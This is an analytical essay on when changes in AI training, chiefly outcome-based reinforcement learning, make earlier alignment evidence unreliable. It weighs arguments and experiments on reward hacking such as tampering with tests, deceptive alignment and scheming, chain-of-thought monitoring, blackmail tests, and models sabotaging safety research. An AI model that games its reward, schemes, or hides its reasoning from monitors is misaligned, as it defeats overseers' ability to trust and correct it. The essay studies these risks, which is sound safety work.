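# When a change in AI development makes old alignment evidence unreliable: safety-relevant novelty and engineering novelty

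## Two ways for a change in AI to be new

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. A company that calls a model aligned relies on alignment evidence, which is any observation that supports the claim, such as test results, the reasoning a model writes out, findings about its internal workings, or experiments on models trained for the purpose. All of this evidence comes from particular models built in particular ways. Companies keep changing how they build models, and after each change someone has to judge how much of the earlier evidence still applies to the new model.

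To judge whether old alignment evidence still applies to a new system, people often ask first whether the system rests on a new idea. They expect the evidence to hold if the system is a larger version of the old technology, and they expect to start again if it is a breakthrough. Another test is whether the change altered what training rewards, how far the system acts on its own, or how well people can read its reasoning, regardless of how original the change was. The two tests give different results in some of the most important cases because of how developers make a model and what they then observe about it.

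### How developers make a current model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text, most of it human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. This is imitation training, because the network improves only by matching what the writers wrote. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

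The later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, receives a score called a reward, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would favour, and those predictions serve as the reward for the language model. AI systems have since taken over much of the judging. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes two main methods of alignment training now in use. In one, evaluators, usually AI systems, score a model's actions against a written specification or "constitution". The other shapes training data so that the model draws on the well-behaved part of what it absorbed in pretraining.

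Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a model problems with checkable answers, such as a mathematics question or a program that must pass certain tests, and rewards it only for whether the result passes. Before answering, the model writes a chain of thought, its intermediate reasoning in words, and training strengthens whatever reasoning tended to lead to a pass. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made this kind of "reasoning model" widely known. One hazard of the method is reward hacking. For example, a model that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as one that fixes the program.

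### Four kinds of alignment evidence

The most familiar evidence comes from behavioural tests, which put a model in a situation and record what it does. Some test for agentic misalignment by giving a model working as an agent an opportunity to act against the people it works for, for example by blackmailing them. Jan Leike of Anthropic reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the rate of such misalignment fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. Developers publish sets of behavioural tests with each release, but the tests also change, which makes results harder to compare between years. After publishing the safety document for its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI (2026) updated part of the document's alignment suite and added an appendix with Astra's results on the new versions.

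A second kind of evidence is the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, gives two reasons why reading it can be informative. The first, necessity, is that a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next, so a long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. The second, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud even when they could manage without it. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward have often announced the plan in words such as "Let's hack". Training that scores only the final answer puts no direct pressure on them to keep such thoughts out of the text.

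Interpretability research tries to read the computation inside the network. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists detecting a misaligned model that has learned to pass the tests as one possible use, but adds that the field was not yet mature enough to do this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic explains that interpretability is attractive because a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it is much less clear that it can get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting.

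Finally, researchers build "model organisms", which are models trained to have a known fault, and test whether their methods find or remove it. Because they put the fault there, they know what the methods should find, which they never know with an ordinary model. Hubinger suspects that the best future evidence that a training procedure is safe will come from trying it on model organisms first.

Each of these methods depends on an assumption about the system. A behavioural test is informative if the model acts in the test as it would in use. Written reasoning is informative if the important thinking happens in writing and nothing has taught the model to disguise it. Interpretability tools depend on the network storing and processing information in the form they were built to detect, and model organisms depend on an artificial fault resembling the ones ordinary training would produce. When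 a developer changes how it builds its models, one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

### Prosaic AGI and the assumption behind it

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked on RLHF at OpenAI, posed the best-known version of the question about new ideas. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work. Christiano defined prosaic AGI as AGI that people build without learning any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence or encountering any "unknown unknowns". Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 per cent and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

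Christiano made this argument in reply to people who thought nobody could do useful alignment work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. If AGI needs no new ideas, he replied, we already know roughly what it will look like and the work can start now. The alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on the missing details, such as the network's architecture or the exact method of optimisation. Even when a detail matters a great deal, researchers can work on the most likely possibility, so knowing the answer in advance would speed them up by at most one divided by that possibility's probability. If the most likely design has a one in four chance of being right, knowing the answer would make the work at most four times faster.

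Christiano's claim was about when research could begin, and it did not reflect optimism about existing methods. He expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, and saw no ready way to make reinforcement learning serve human wishes instead of some easily calculated score. He also did not conclude, though a reader easily might, that whatever works on today's models will work on tomorrow's as long as nobody has a brilliant idea in between.

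The prosaic view has done well as a forecast. *What just happened?*, an October 2026 essay otherwise very critical of where Christiano's programme led, grants that AGI is now much closer and that the field has learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence on the way.

The argument, though, depends on transfer, which means that a method or finding from one system must still work or hold true for another. The absence of new ideas is one reason to expect transfer, and it can serve as a proxy when nothing better is available. But either can occur without the other. Christiano also argued that alignment work on prosaic systems would probably be useful even if AGI did contain a new idea, since such an AGI would still use many of the same techniques. Conversely, reinforcement learning is decades older than language models, and using it to reward correct answers revealed nothing deep about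 intelligence, yet Korbak and colleagues treat heavy reliance on it as a break. Nearly all the pressure on a model under pretraining plus RLHF came from data that people had written or judged, whereas much of the pressure under outcome-based training does not, so the incentive to stay readable may disappear.

Whether a change in AI development counts as a new paradigm depends on how broadly "paradigm" is defined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and defines it by the scaling of computation and data, the use of learning and search, and algorithmic improvements that make both more efficient. The definition includes tool use and agents built from language models. The paper acknowledges that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate if the paradigm were abandoned. The assumption is sensible for planning, but the definition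 is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that imitates helpful people and an agent that learned by trial and error to run a business. A developer could move from the first to the second without leaving the paradigm and find that most of its alignment evidence no longer applied.

Jon Gauthier, a machine learning researcher, challenged the transfer assumption in 2018 after a workshop on AI safety. Gauthier observed that people justify much safety work on near-future systems by pointing to the far more powerful systems that may follow, and so assume that its solutions will still be relevant when those systems arrive. Gauthier's counterexample was urban transport. In the 1890s, New York had more than a hundred thousand horses, and their manure and carcasses threatened a public health crisis. Planners had good reason to invest in removing the waste. Then the car made that problem irrelevant and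 brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody in the age of horses could have prepared for.

Gauthier concluded from this that the problems researchers are working on may disappear, or that a problem may survive while its solution does not. Pedestrians in the 1890s, for example, also needed protection from collisions, but nothing that protected them from runaway horses looks like an airbag or a stop light. The post lists features of machine learning that might also disappear, including gradient-based learning (the step-by-step adjustment described above), the separation between training a system and deploying it, and the idea that a system optimises discrete tasks. On this view, safety work should hold up whether or not any given feature survives.

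It is a good argument against taking transfer for granted, but a less useful guide to when transfer fails, because losing different items on the list would have very different effects. Replacing gradient-based learning would be a major scientific change, but it might leave a behavioural test about as informative as before. Gradient-based learning has survived, yet developers have still had plenty of trouble with their evidence. Gauthier asked how one could be more specific about which research is "fatally" attached to the present paradigm, and that seems the right question.

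### What a doubtful transfer assumption costs

The transfer assumption is the premise that two systems are alike in the respects that made the evidence informative. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much rides on it. Suppose that before looking at any evidence an evaluator gives a system a probability of 0.5 of being aligned, and that a year of testing raises this to 0.95. The developer then changes the recipe. The evaluator believes with probability *t* that the old evidence carries over in full, and otherwise falls back on the original 0.5:

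P(new system aligned) = *t* × 0.95 + (1 − *t*) × 0.5

The probability that the new system is aligned is 0.905 when *t* is 0.9 and 0.635 when *t* is 0.3. The chance that it is misaligned rises from 5 per cent for the old model to 9.5 per cent in the first case and 36.5 per cent in the second.

Testing the old model further does little to fix this. Even if testing had raised confidence in the old model to 0.999, confidence in the new one at *t* = 0.3 would still be only 0.65. It is more useful to find out whether the two systems are alike, or to test the new one.

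The sum is also optimistic, because it returns the evaluator to the starting point when transfer fails, even though a change can itself make misalignment more likely. If the fallback is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the answer at *t* = 0.3 drops to 0.495, slightly below the starting point. Using a single *t* is a simplification, because each kind of evidence has its own premises and should have its own value.

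There are general reasons to set *t* higher and to set it lower. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavioural targets companies write for present models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. This is some reason to set *t* higher, though a later model can inherit a target without meeting it. *Alignment is not solved* argues that many present methods rely on people being able to read and understand what a model produces, and will not work in the same way once people cannot, which is a reason to set *t* lower. Neither argument is specific enough to settle what an evaluator should do about a particular change to a particular model.

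### Incentives, agency and legibility

The rival test is meant to identify which changes make old alignment evidence unreliable. No single publication seems to set out the whole test. The three-part version here is reconstructed from the work of several authors, most of whom were arguing about something else.

Steven Byrnes's *sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* (2025) draws the plainest distinction between the size of a change and its danger. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond the situations in which its alignment holds. Byrnes leaves open whether the cause would be a big algorithmic advance, a smaller change in training setup like the one behind o1, or simply more scaling, and the argument does not depend on which it is.

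Incentives come first because a model's good behaviour partly reflects what its training rewarded. Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that o1's reliance on reinforcement learning moves us closer to a world where developers must specify their values exactly right to avoid catastrophe. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from the following month, accepts pure language modelling with RLHF added for helpfulness, but objects to using reinforcement learning to greatly increase a model's abilities. RLHF is also reinforcement learning, so the post's distinction does not depend on which technique is newer.

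Hubinger puts numbers on a similar distinction. In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. He has since cut this to between 1 and 5 per cent, because he thinks training a system to predict produces a predictor rather than an agent. In 2024 he also gave a 20 to 25 per cent chance that large amounts of outcome-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods would produce it. He still finds this route the most worrying, and in late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun it. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can think current models are "pretty well aligned" and still expect that observation to go out of date.

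Pachocki gives a fairly concrete account of how this might happen, writing that a model whose thoughts look aligned can learn to bend them towards the goal if it gets enough further training on very hard objectives. Observations made before that training would then describe a disposition the model no longer has.

Agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, matters because most evidence about a chatbot concerns what it says. Developers can turn a model into an agent without changing its weights by adding a scaffold, software that lets it call tools, keep notes and act repeatedly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two hopes that people often conflate: that behaviour trained into a model carries over to real situations, and that it carries over once the model has a scaffold. Earlier work had concentrated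 on the first. On the second, the paper reports signs, which it describes as preliminary, that established training methods applied to the bare language model do not change the resulting agent's behaviour as desired. If this holds up, adding a scaffold can invalidate a whole class of tests, even though it involves almost no research.

Legibility is the most direct of the three because it determines whether a kind of evidence exists at all. A commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* predicts that almost nothing learned about faithful chains of thought would transfer to a system that reasons in "pure neuralese", meaning internal numbers with no words. Unusual architectures differ in how far they go in that direction. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on looped transformers (networks that run the same layers several times per token), gives more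 weight to how many steps a model can take silently than to the design that allows them.

Demski and Korbak et al. disagree about how o1's training affected legibility. Demski thought that this kind of training takes models further from interpretability than GPT-4, whose prompted reasoning bore at least some relation to how it reached an answer. Korbak et al. consider the older models' prompted reasoning less trustworthy, because RLHF pushed it to look helpful and harmless like everything else those models wrote. They argue that outcome-based training first made the chain of thought better evidence, but may make it worse again if developers scale it much further. They seem right about the direct incentives. Their account also means that a change can be highly relevant to safety and still, for a while, improve what people can observe.

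### Two scales

Engineering novelty is how new a change is as a technical or scientific idea. Safety-relevant novelty is how much the change alters training incentives, agency or legibility, and therefore what earlier alignment evidence can show. Both are matters of degree, but a table with two levels of each is enough to show when a change is new in one sense but not the other.

| | Low safety-relevant novelty | High safety-relevant novelty |
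|---|---|---|
| **Low engineering novelty** | A routine efficiency gain that gives the same performance for less computing | A switch from rewarding preferred answers to rewarding checked results, using long-known methods |
| **High engineering novelty** | A new network design with the same rewards and the same job, which must still reason in text | A new network design that can reason at length without words |

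Someone who watches only for new ideas will be needlessly alarmed by a novel design that leaves the model's rewards, job and written reasoning unchanged. It is a worse mistake to accept without scrutiny a familiar method that changes what the model is rewarded for. That mistake is also easier to make, because most progress in AI doesn't come from breakthroughs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, and sorts possible future developments by how novel the architecture or the optimisation is. That is a reasonable way to sort them for forecasting capabilities, but a developer who waited for a paradigm shift before re-examining its alignment evidence might never re-examine it.

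Engineering novelty still matters, because interpretability tools are often specific to one architecture and can fail on a new design even if nothing else has changed. An unfamiliar system may also violate an assumption that nobody had thought to write down, and Genewein and colleagues call the effects of true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. A new idea is therefore a reason to examine the three properties more closely, but it does not determine what that examination will find.

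An assessment of any actual change should establish how new the idea was, what it altered, which evidence became unreliable, and which remained reliable. The last two questions need separate answers because a change seldom makes all the evidence unreliable. If a model stops reasoning in words, a monitor that reads its chain of thought becomes useless, but a test that counts how often the model deletes files without permission still measures the same thing. If a model that still reasons in words is instead put in charge of a company's servers for a week, its reasoning may remain just as readable, but the old test may be far too short to cover the job.

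## From imitating people to rewarding results

Outcome-based reinforcement learning has little engineering novelty but a great deal of safety-relevant novelty. Researchers described actor-critic methods, in which one part of a system acts and another part estimates how well it is doing, in 1983. In 1992 Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, a rule that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Most of what came later refines that rule. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it then used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO is a variation on PPO, a 2017 algorithm that modifies REINFORCE to limit how much each update changes the model's behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Cohere found that plain REINFORCE did better than PPO at training language models on human feedback.

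The change lies in what training pushes the model towards, and the formulas show it quite clearly.

### Three training objectives

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy:

loss = average of −log p(next token | text so far)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continued that kind of text in each way. If most people who wrote about a puzzle got it wrong, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting the wrong answer.

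RLHF uses a score instead, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

The reference is a copy of the model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving that answer and the reference's. A larger β penalizes drifting from the reference more heavily. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). If β is 0.5, an answer that scores one point more than another has its odds against that answer multiplied by e², or about 7.4. An answer that the reference would never give keeps a probability of zero. RLHF therefore reweights answers the model could already give, most of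 which it learned from people.

GRPO starts from a group of attempts at the same problem. A checker gives each attempt a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into "advantages" by comparing each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets 2 right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If all 8 attempts are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

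How an attempt reached its answer does not affect the calculation. If one of the two correct attempts is a sound derivation and the other a lucky guess, both get +1.73. A reward hack that gets past the checker would get the same. A passing attempt is also reinforced more strongly when fewer attempts pass. If only one of 8 passes, its advantage is +2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size. On a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly, if the only attempt to pass did so by cheating, it would get that maximum advantage.

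DeepSeek's published version of GRPO also includes a KL penalty, but this keeps the model close to human behaviour only in a limited sense. Suppose the reference model tampers with the tests in 1 per cent of its attempts, and training makes the model tamper every time without otherwise changing how it writes. The KL divergence is then log 100, or about 4.6. It is the same if the reference model instead finds the real solution in 1 per cent of its attempts and training makes the model find it every time. A penalty weight β high enough to prevent the first change would therefore also prevent the second, which is the one the developer wants. The penalty does keep the text fluent, because gibberish is very improbable under the reference model, but fluent text can still set out a plan with terrible consequences.

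### The case that imitation is safer

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter give the most direct argument that the first of these objectives is the safe one. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so the better the training works, the less likely such behaviour becomes.

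Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter consider involve some part of the imitator acquiring aims of its own and taking over. One, drawn from David Krueger, is that "accomplish this optimally" can be a simpler description of what people do than "accomplish this as a human would", so the model may learn to be an optimiser by mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to account for all of its data, and nobody in the data, however thorough, ever took over the world just to be sure of finishing a task. They give a similar answer to a worry they attribute to Gwern Branwen, that a model might take itself to be writing a story about a superintelligence and act the story out. The human author the model is imitating doesn't know how to take over the real world, so the plan in the story wouldn't work.

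The hardest case is deceptive alignment, an idea from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this case, a goal-directed part of the network understands that it is in training, imitates people well so that training does not change it, and pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent that exists only because it helps predict the next human action has no need to believe that it lives on a computer on Earth, or that anything will continue after the current prediction. They add that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network actually imitates people. "A rock could do that," they write, so each adjustment of the network should tend to replace the subagent with something simpler or more useful. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

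The argument seems strong for imitation, but it depends on the training objective. A planner hidden inside a pure imitator takes up capacity without improving the imitation, whereas outcome rewards strengthen parts of the network that work out how to get the result, so the second reply no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter say explicitly that they worry about other types of AI, and they complain that people extend the deceptive alignment argument from the reinforcement learners in the 2019 paper's examples to imitators. Their own conclusion about imitators can't be extended to reinforcement learners either.

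A real language model also differs from an ideal imitator. Internet text contains fiction, data dumps and a fair amount of malice, and a network may generalise from it in ways that no person would. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, made death threats to users. This failure of imitation was far less serious than human extinction, but it shows that the claim "advanced imitators imitate well" is partly a prediction about future training.

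### A reassuring claim that names its own conditions

Developers do not sell models trained only to imitate people, so a useful claim has to cover at least some reinforcement learning. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that it was implausible that continuing to scale up networks and running "pretraining + light RLHF" could produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power or protect its own goals later. Turner excluded any setup that purposely trains an AI to be agentic and autonomous.

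A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* then described such a setup, in which developers train a generally powerful model, capable of long internal reasoning, for an extremely long time on rich tasks that reward outcomes, until it learns to pursue specific results in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea and more dangerous than pretraining a language model, though not obviously doomed by default. Another commenter accepted the original claim as stated but put the chance of a schemer closer to 5 per cent than to 0.1 per cent.

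Someone else asked what "light" meant. The person who answered defined it as RLHF that steers the model at a high level without teaching it qualitatively new things. They were unsure where the limit lay, but said that one round of direct preference optimisation (a simpler form of training on people's preferences) with fewer than 100,000 examples would surely count. They already doubted that GPT-4 or Claude 3 fitted the definition, and suspected that their developers had used quite a lot of outcome-based training on coding.

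One safeguard depended on this definition. If RLHF teaches a model nothing new, a developer can train a second copy of the pretrained model to monitor the first, and the two will be about equally competent. One reply objected that generating a harmful plan can still be easier than recognising one, especially if the plan consists of many small, innocent-looking steps. Once reinforcement learning teaches new skills, the monitor is also less competent than the model it watches.

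Turner's claim has held up well because Turner specified the training regime it applied to. Readers can therefore tell, without refuting the claim, that it does not cover a model trained heavily on results. Its weak point is the word "light", because a developer could leave the regime gradually, over successive training runs, without anyone noticing when it happened.

### Where a model's competence comes from

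Steven Byrnes gives the most general version of this worry, mainly in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He asks why an AI's output is competent at all, given that random output almost never is. He answers that present language models produce competent output because it is mostly what a human would write in similar circumstances. A pure reinforcement learner does so because past rewards favoured plans of that kind. Byrnes illustrates the explanation for language models with "somewhat-made-up" probabilities that a model produces a difficult proof. The last column here shows each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability.

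| After this stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RLHF or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | 30% | 4.9 |

On these numbers, pretraining supplies about 95 per cent of the bits, a little below the 99 per cent that Byrnes uses as shorthand, but this supports the same point. Counted in percentage points, however, outcome-based training supplies 29 of the 30. Both counts are correct, but the count in bits is a better guide to where the model's repertoire came from, and the count in percentage points is a better guide to which part of it a user will see. The last two stages together make the proof 300 times as likely, and the same amount of selection could make a rare bad behaviour common.

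Byrnes thinks people are reasoning correctly when they find today's models nice and doubt that the niceness is a front. Human kindness is usually not the first step of a ruthless scheme, and a system that copies human behaviour copies that pattern too. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that stays nice, niceness that would turn to treachery given an opportunity, and a remainder that is grumpy or incoherent. RLHF removes most of the remainder but leaves the ratio of the two kinds of niceness about the same, because raters can't tell them apart. Outcome-based training selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share as it makes models more competent. Fixing faulty training tasks would reduce the increase that comes with a given gain in competence, since early tasks often let models succeed by lying or cheating. Byrnes does not know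 whether anyone can eliminate the increase entirely.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that punishing an AI for lying looks the same to the AI as punishing it for getting caught. RLHF has avoided the worst consequences because it is weak. It adds little competence, and developers use the KL penalty to limit how far it can change the model. Without that limit, the model finds some harmless oddity that the reward happens to favour, such as repeating the word "bean". A training stage that is supposed to produce most of a system's abilities can't be restricted so tightly.

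*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) turns this into a dilemma about artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human. Byrnes sees only two sources of impressive competence, imitation and consequentialism. Consequentialism here means searching for actions that bring about a desired result. One possibility is that language models keep relying on imitation and never get far beyond what people have written, but another kind of AI does. The other is that someone finds a way to give language models the full power of consequentialism. Byrnes thinks the first is more likely, but expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

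The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nothing useful lies between imitating people and rewarding results. One commenter pointed out that a model built on human imitation might pursue results in a human way, with human scruples, as inventors and founders do. Byrnes answers that the influence of pretraining fades as reinforcement learning takes over, especially if the system goes on learning indefinitely. The argument therefore depends on how much of that influence remains after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and existing models provide some evidence about that.

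### How much reinforcement learning can teach

In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025), Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, makes the best case that a lot is left. DeepSeek-R1 can reason about consequences, and for long enough to plan a takeover. It has extensive knowledge of AI training and sometimes hacks its rewards. Roger says that in 2022 he might have thought such a model had a non-negligible chance of scheming. Yet its written reasoning shows no scheming in ordinary training environments, and neither does the reasoning of R1-Zero, a sister model whose reasoning nobody had trained to look harmless.

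An older explanation does not account for this. Joe Carlsmith suggested in a report on scheming that training might remove schemers because scheming wastes computation that could go into the task. Roger doubts that this matters for a model that can write thousands of words before answering, and puts the chance at 75 per cent that R1-Zero's training would not have removed scheming if it had been there at the start.

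Roger's own explanation starts from the amount of information each stage of training adds. Training a base model on a few megabytes of the reasoning model's transcripts can turn it into an approximate copy of that model, but nothing much smaller than the base model's terabytes of weights is enough to reproduce what it learned in pretraining. So this kind of reinforcement learning adds very little to what the model already learned, and its reasoning steps stay close to those a person would take. A single pass through the network may be quite alien, but Roger thinks dangerous scheming, like other long reasoning, would have to go through the human-like text.

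The quantity is small because a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. A million episodes therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. If the model passes only 1 per cent of the time, the total falls to around 10 kilobytes. Roger's figure of a few megabytes is larger because it counts whole transcripts.

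Most of that small amount of information doesn't affect the model's motives. Roger guesses that R1 was already trying as hard as it could ten steps into a run of about 10,000, and that the rest of the run taught it which mathematical strategies work. Teaching a model to try hard might take a few kilobytes. Those kilobytes could in principle lead to scheming, but a schemer has to guess what its trainers will reward, which present models do badly, so training should more easily produce a character that simply does the task. The model's short answers and its long reasoning also come from the same weights, so a pleasant manner in one probably carries over to the other.

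Roger estimates about a 15 per cent chance of scheming in the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the 25 per cent he might have given in 2022. The estimate accounts for any countermeasures developers take. He still calls the risk high, has hardly changed his view of vastly superhuman systems, and supports a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

The information argument is sound, but it limits how much a model learns, not how much its behaviour changes, since one bit can be enough to turn a behaviour on or off. Roger accepts that megabytes are enough to produce a human-like schemer, so he also needs to claim that actual rewards do not push models towards scheming. He also expects the human influence to become less certain. One of his proposed experiments would rewrite a model's reasoning in plain terms every thousand steps or so and check that the model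 still performs well. He gives an 80 per cent chance that this would work for all models of the time, but only 50 per cent for the first AI that speeds up safety research tenfold.

### Schoen's objection

Roger had written that reward hacks never look like an attempt to work out the reward from first principles and then exploit it. Bronson Schoen, who co-authored a study of the reasoning of OpenAI models, replied that this was "unambiguously wrong" for those models. Schoen cited transcripts from an experimental OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning for capabilities. In many different environments, the model reasoned explicitly and at great length about what the reward might be. As this training went on, it also showed more awareness of its situation, and its reasoning became harder to read.

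Roger added the qualification "in regular training environments". Many of the transcripts came from environments designed to tempt a model into breaking rules and hiding it, and Roger thinks a real schemer would scheme without the temptation. Schoen did not think this settled the matter, because some of the tests gave the model no goal at all. The pressure came from documents it happened to find, from which it learned that doing too well would block its deployment and lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. Roger counted this type of result among the strongest evidence for scheming, though still not very strong.

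Schoen and Roger also explain R1's good behaviour differently. Schoen thinks R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals, and that it has none because developers don't yet often train models on long tasks. On that account, a model can think about its reward a great deal without being a schemer, but R1's good behaviour stops being reassuring once training tasks get longer. Roger's explanation would still hold if tasks got longer, provided reinforcement learning still added little to what models learn from human material. R1's clean transcripts fit both explanations, so we can't use them to tell which is right, even though the two lead to different advice about the next model. Part of Roger's case is that models are poor at reasoning about what gets rewarded, but Schoen's examples show that this depends on the model.

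### How much would be too much

Developers have clearly moved towards reinforcement learning since R1, but there are few public figures for its share of their computing. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the state of post-training (the stages after pretraining) with that of pretraining at the start of 2023, when it was becoming too expensive for most researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came at roughly the time laboratories turned to reasoning models, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

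In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss cannot measure such a gain because, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. Pachocki himself had named advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Such a limit would also give laboratories a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the argument from imitation does not cover.

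The share of computing used for reinforcement learning is a poor measure of whether Roger's argument still holds, because reinforcement learning provides far less information per unit of computation than pretraining does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a difficult task may take more than a million tokens per attempt, so a pass-or-fail reward gives less than one bit per million tokens. That is something like a millionth of the information that pretraining provides for the same computation. Even if reinforcement learning took 99 per cent of the computing, it would provide only about one ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining. The information per unit of computation falls further as tasks get longer.

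If we count only bits, then, reinforcement learning could take any realistic share of computing without undermining Roger's argument. Supplying even one gigabyte would take eight billion pass-or-fail episodes, each worth a full bit. Pretraining also limits what reinforcement learning can find. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a group of 8 tries, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which uses chess to study how best to divide computing between the two stages, cites theoretical work concluding that later training succeeds only if the pretrained model already assigns enough probability to good answers.

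Other changes could undermine it at any share. If a judge graded a hundred separate steps in each attempt, training could provide a hundred times as much information. If a developer pretrained its next model on large amounts of text written by the last one, the "human-like" starting point would include the results of earlier reinforcement learning, and a count of the new model's own episodes would miss them. Roger allows for AI-written text in pretraining but assumes that the AIs that wrote it were not schemers.

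A better threshold, already present in Roger's evidence, is how much of the finished model's transcripts a developer must train the base model on to recover the finished model's abilities. If a few megabytes still suffice, the first half of the argument holds for the new model, however much was spent on reinforcement learning. If it takes gigabytes, the model has learned a great deal from reinforcement learning that was not in the human-like prior, and the 15 per cent no longer has that support. The second half, that the rewards do not favour scheming, needs separate evidence in either case. In the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, an amount of learning that looks tiny in bytes already accounts for much of the difference between two generations of models, which is a reason to want that separate evidence soon.

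## What experiments show about outcome rewards and alignment

The best-known test of whether outcome rewards can damage a model's alignment is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about reward hacks, for instance through documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could pass them by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests at about the same point in training, such as trying to sabotage safety research.

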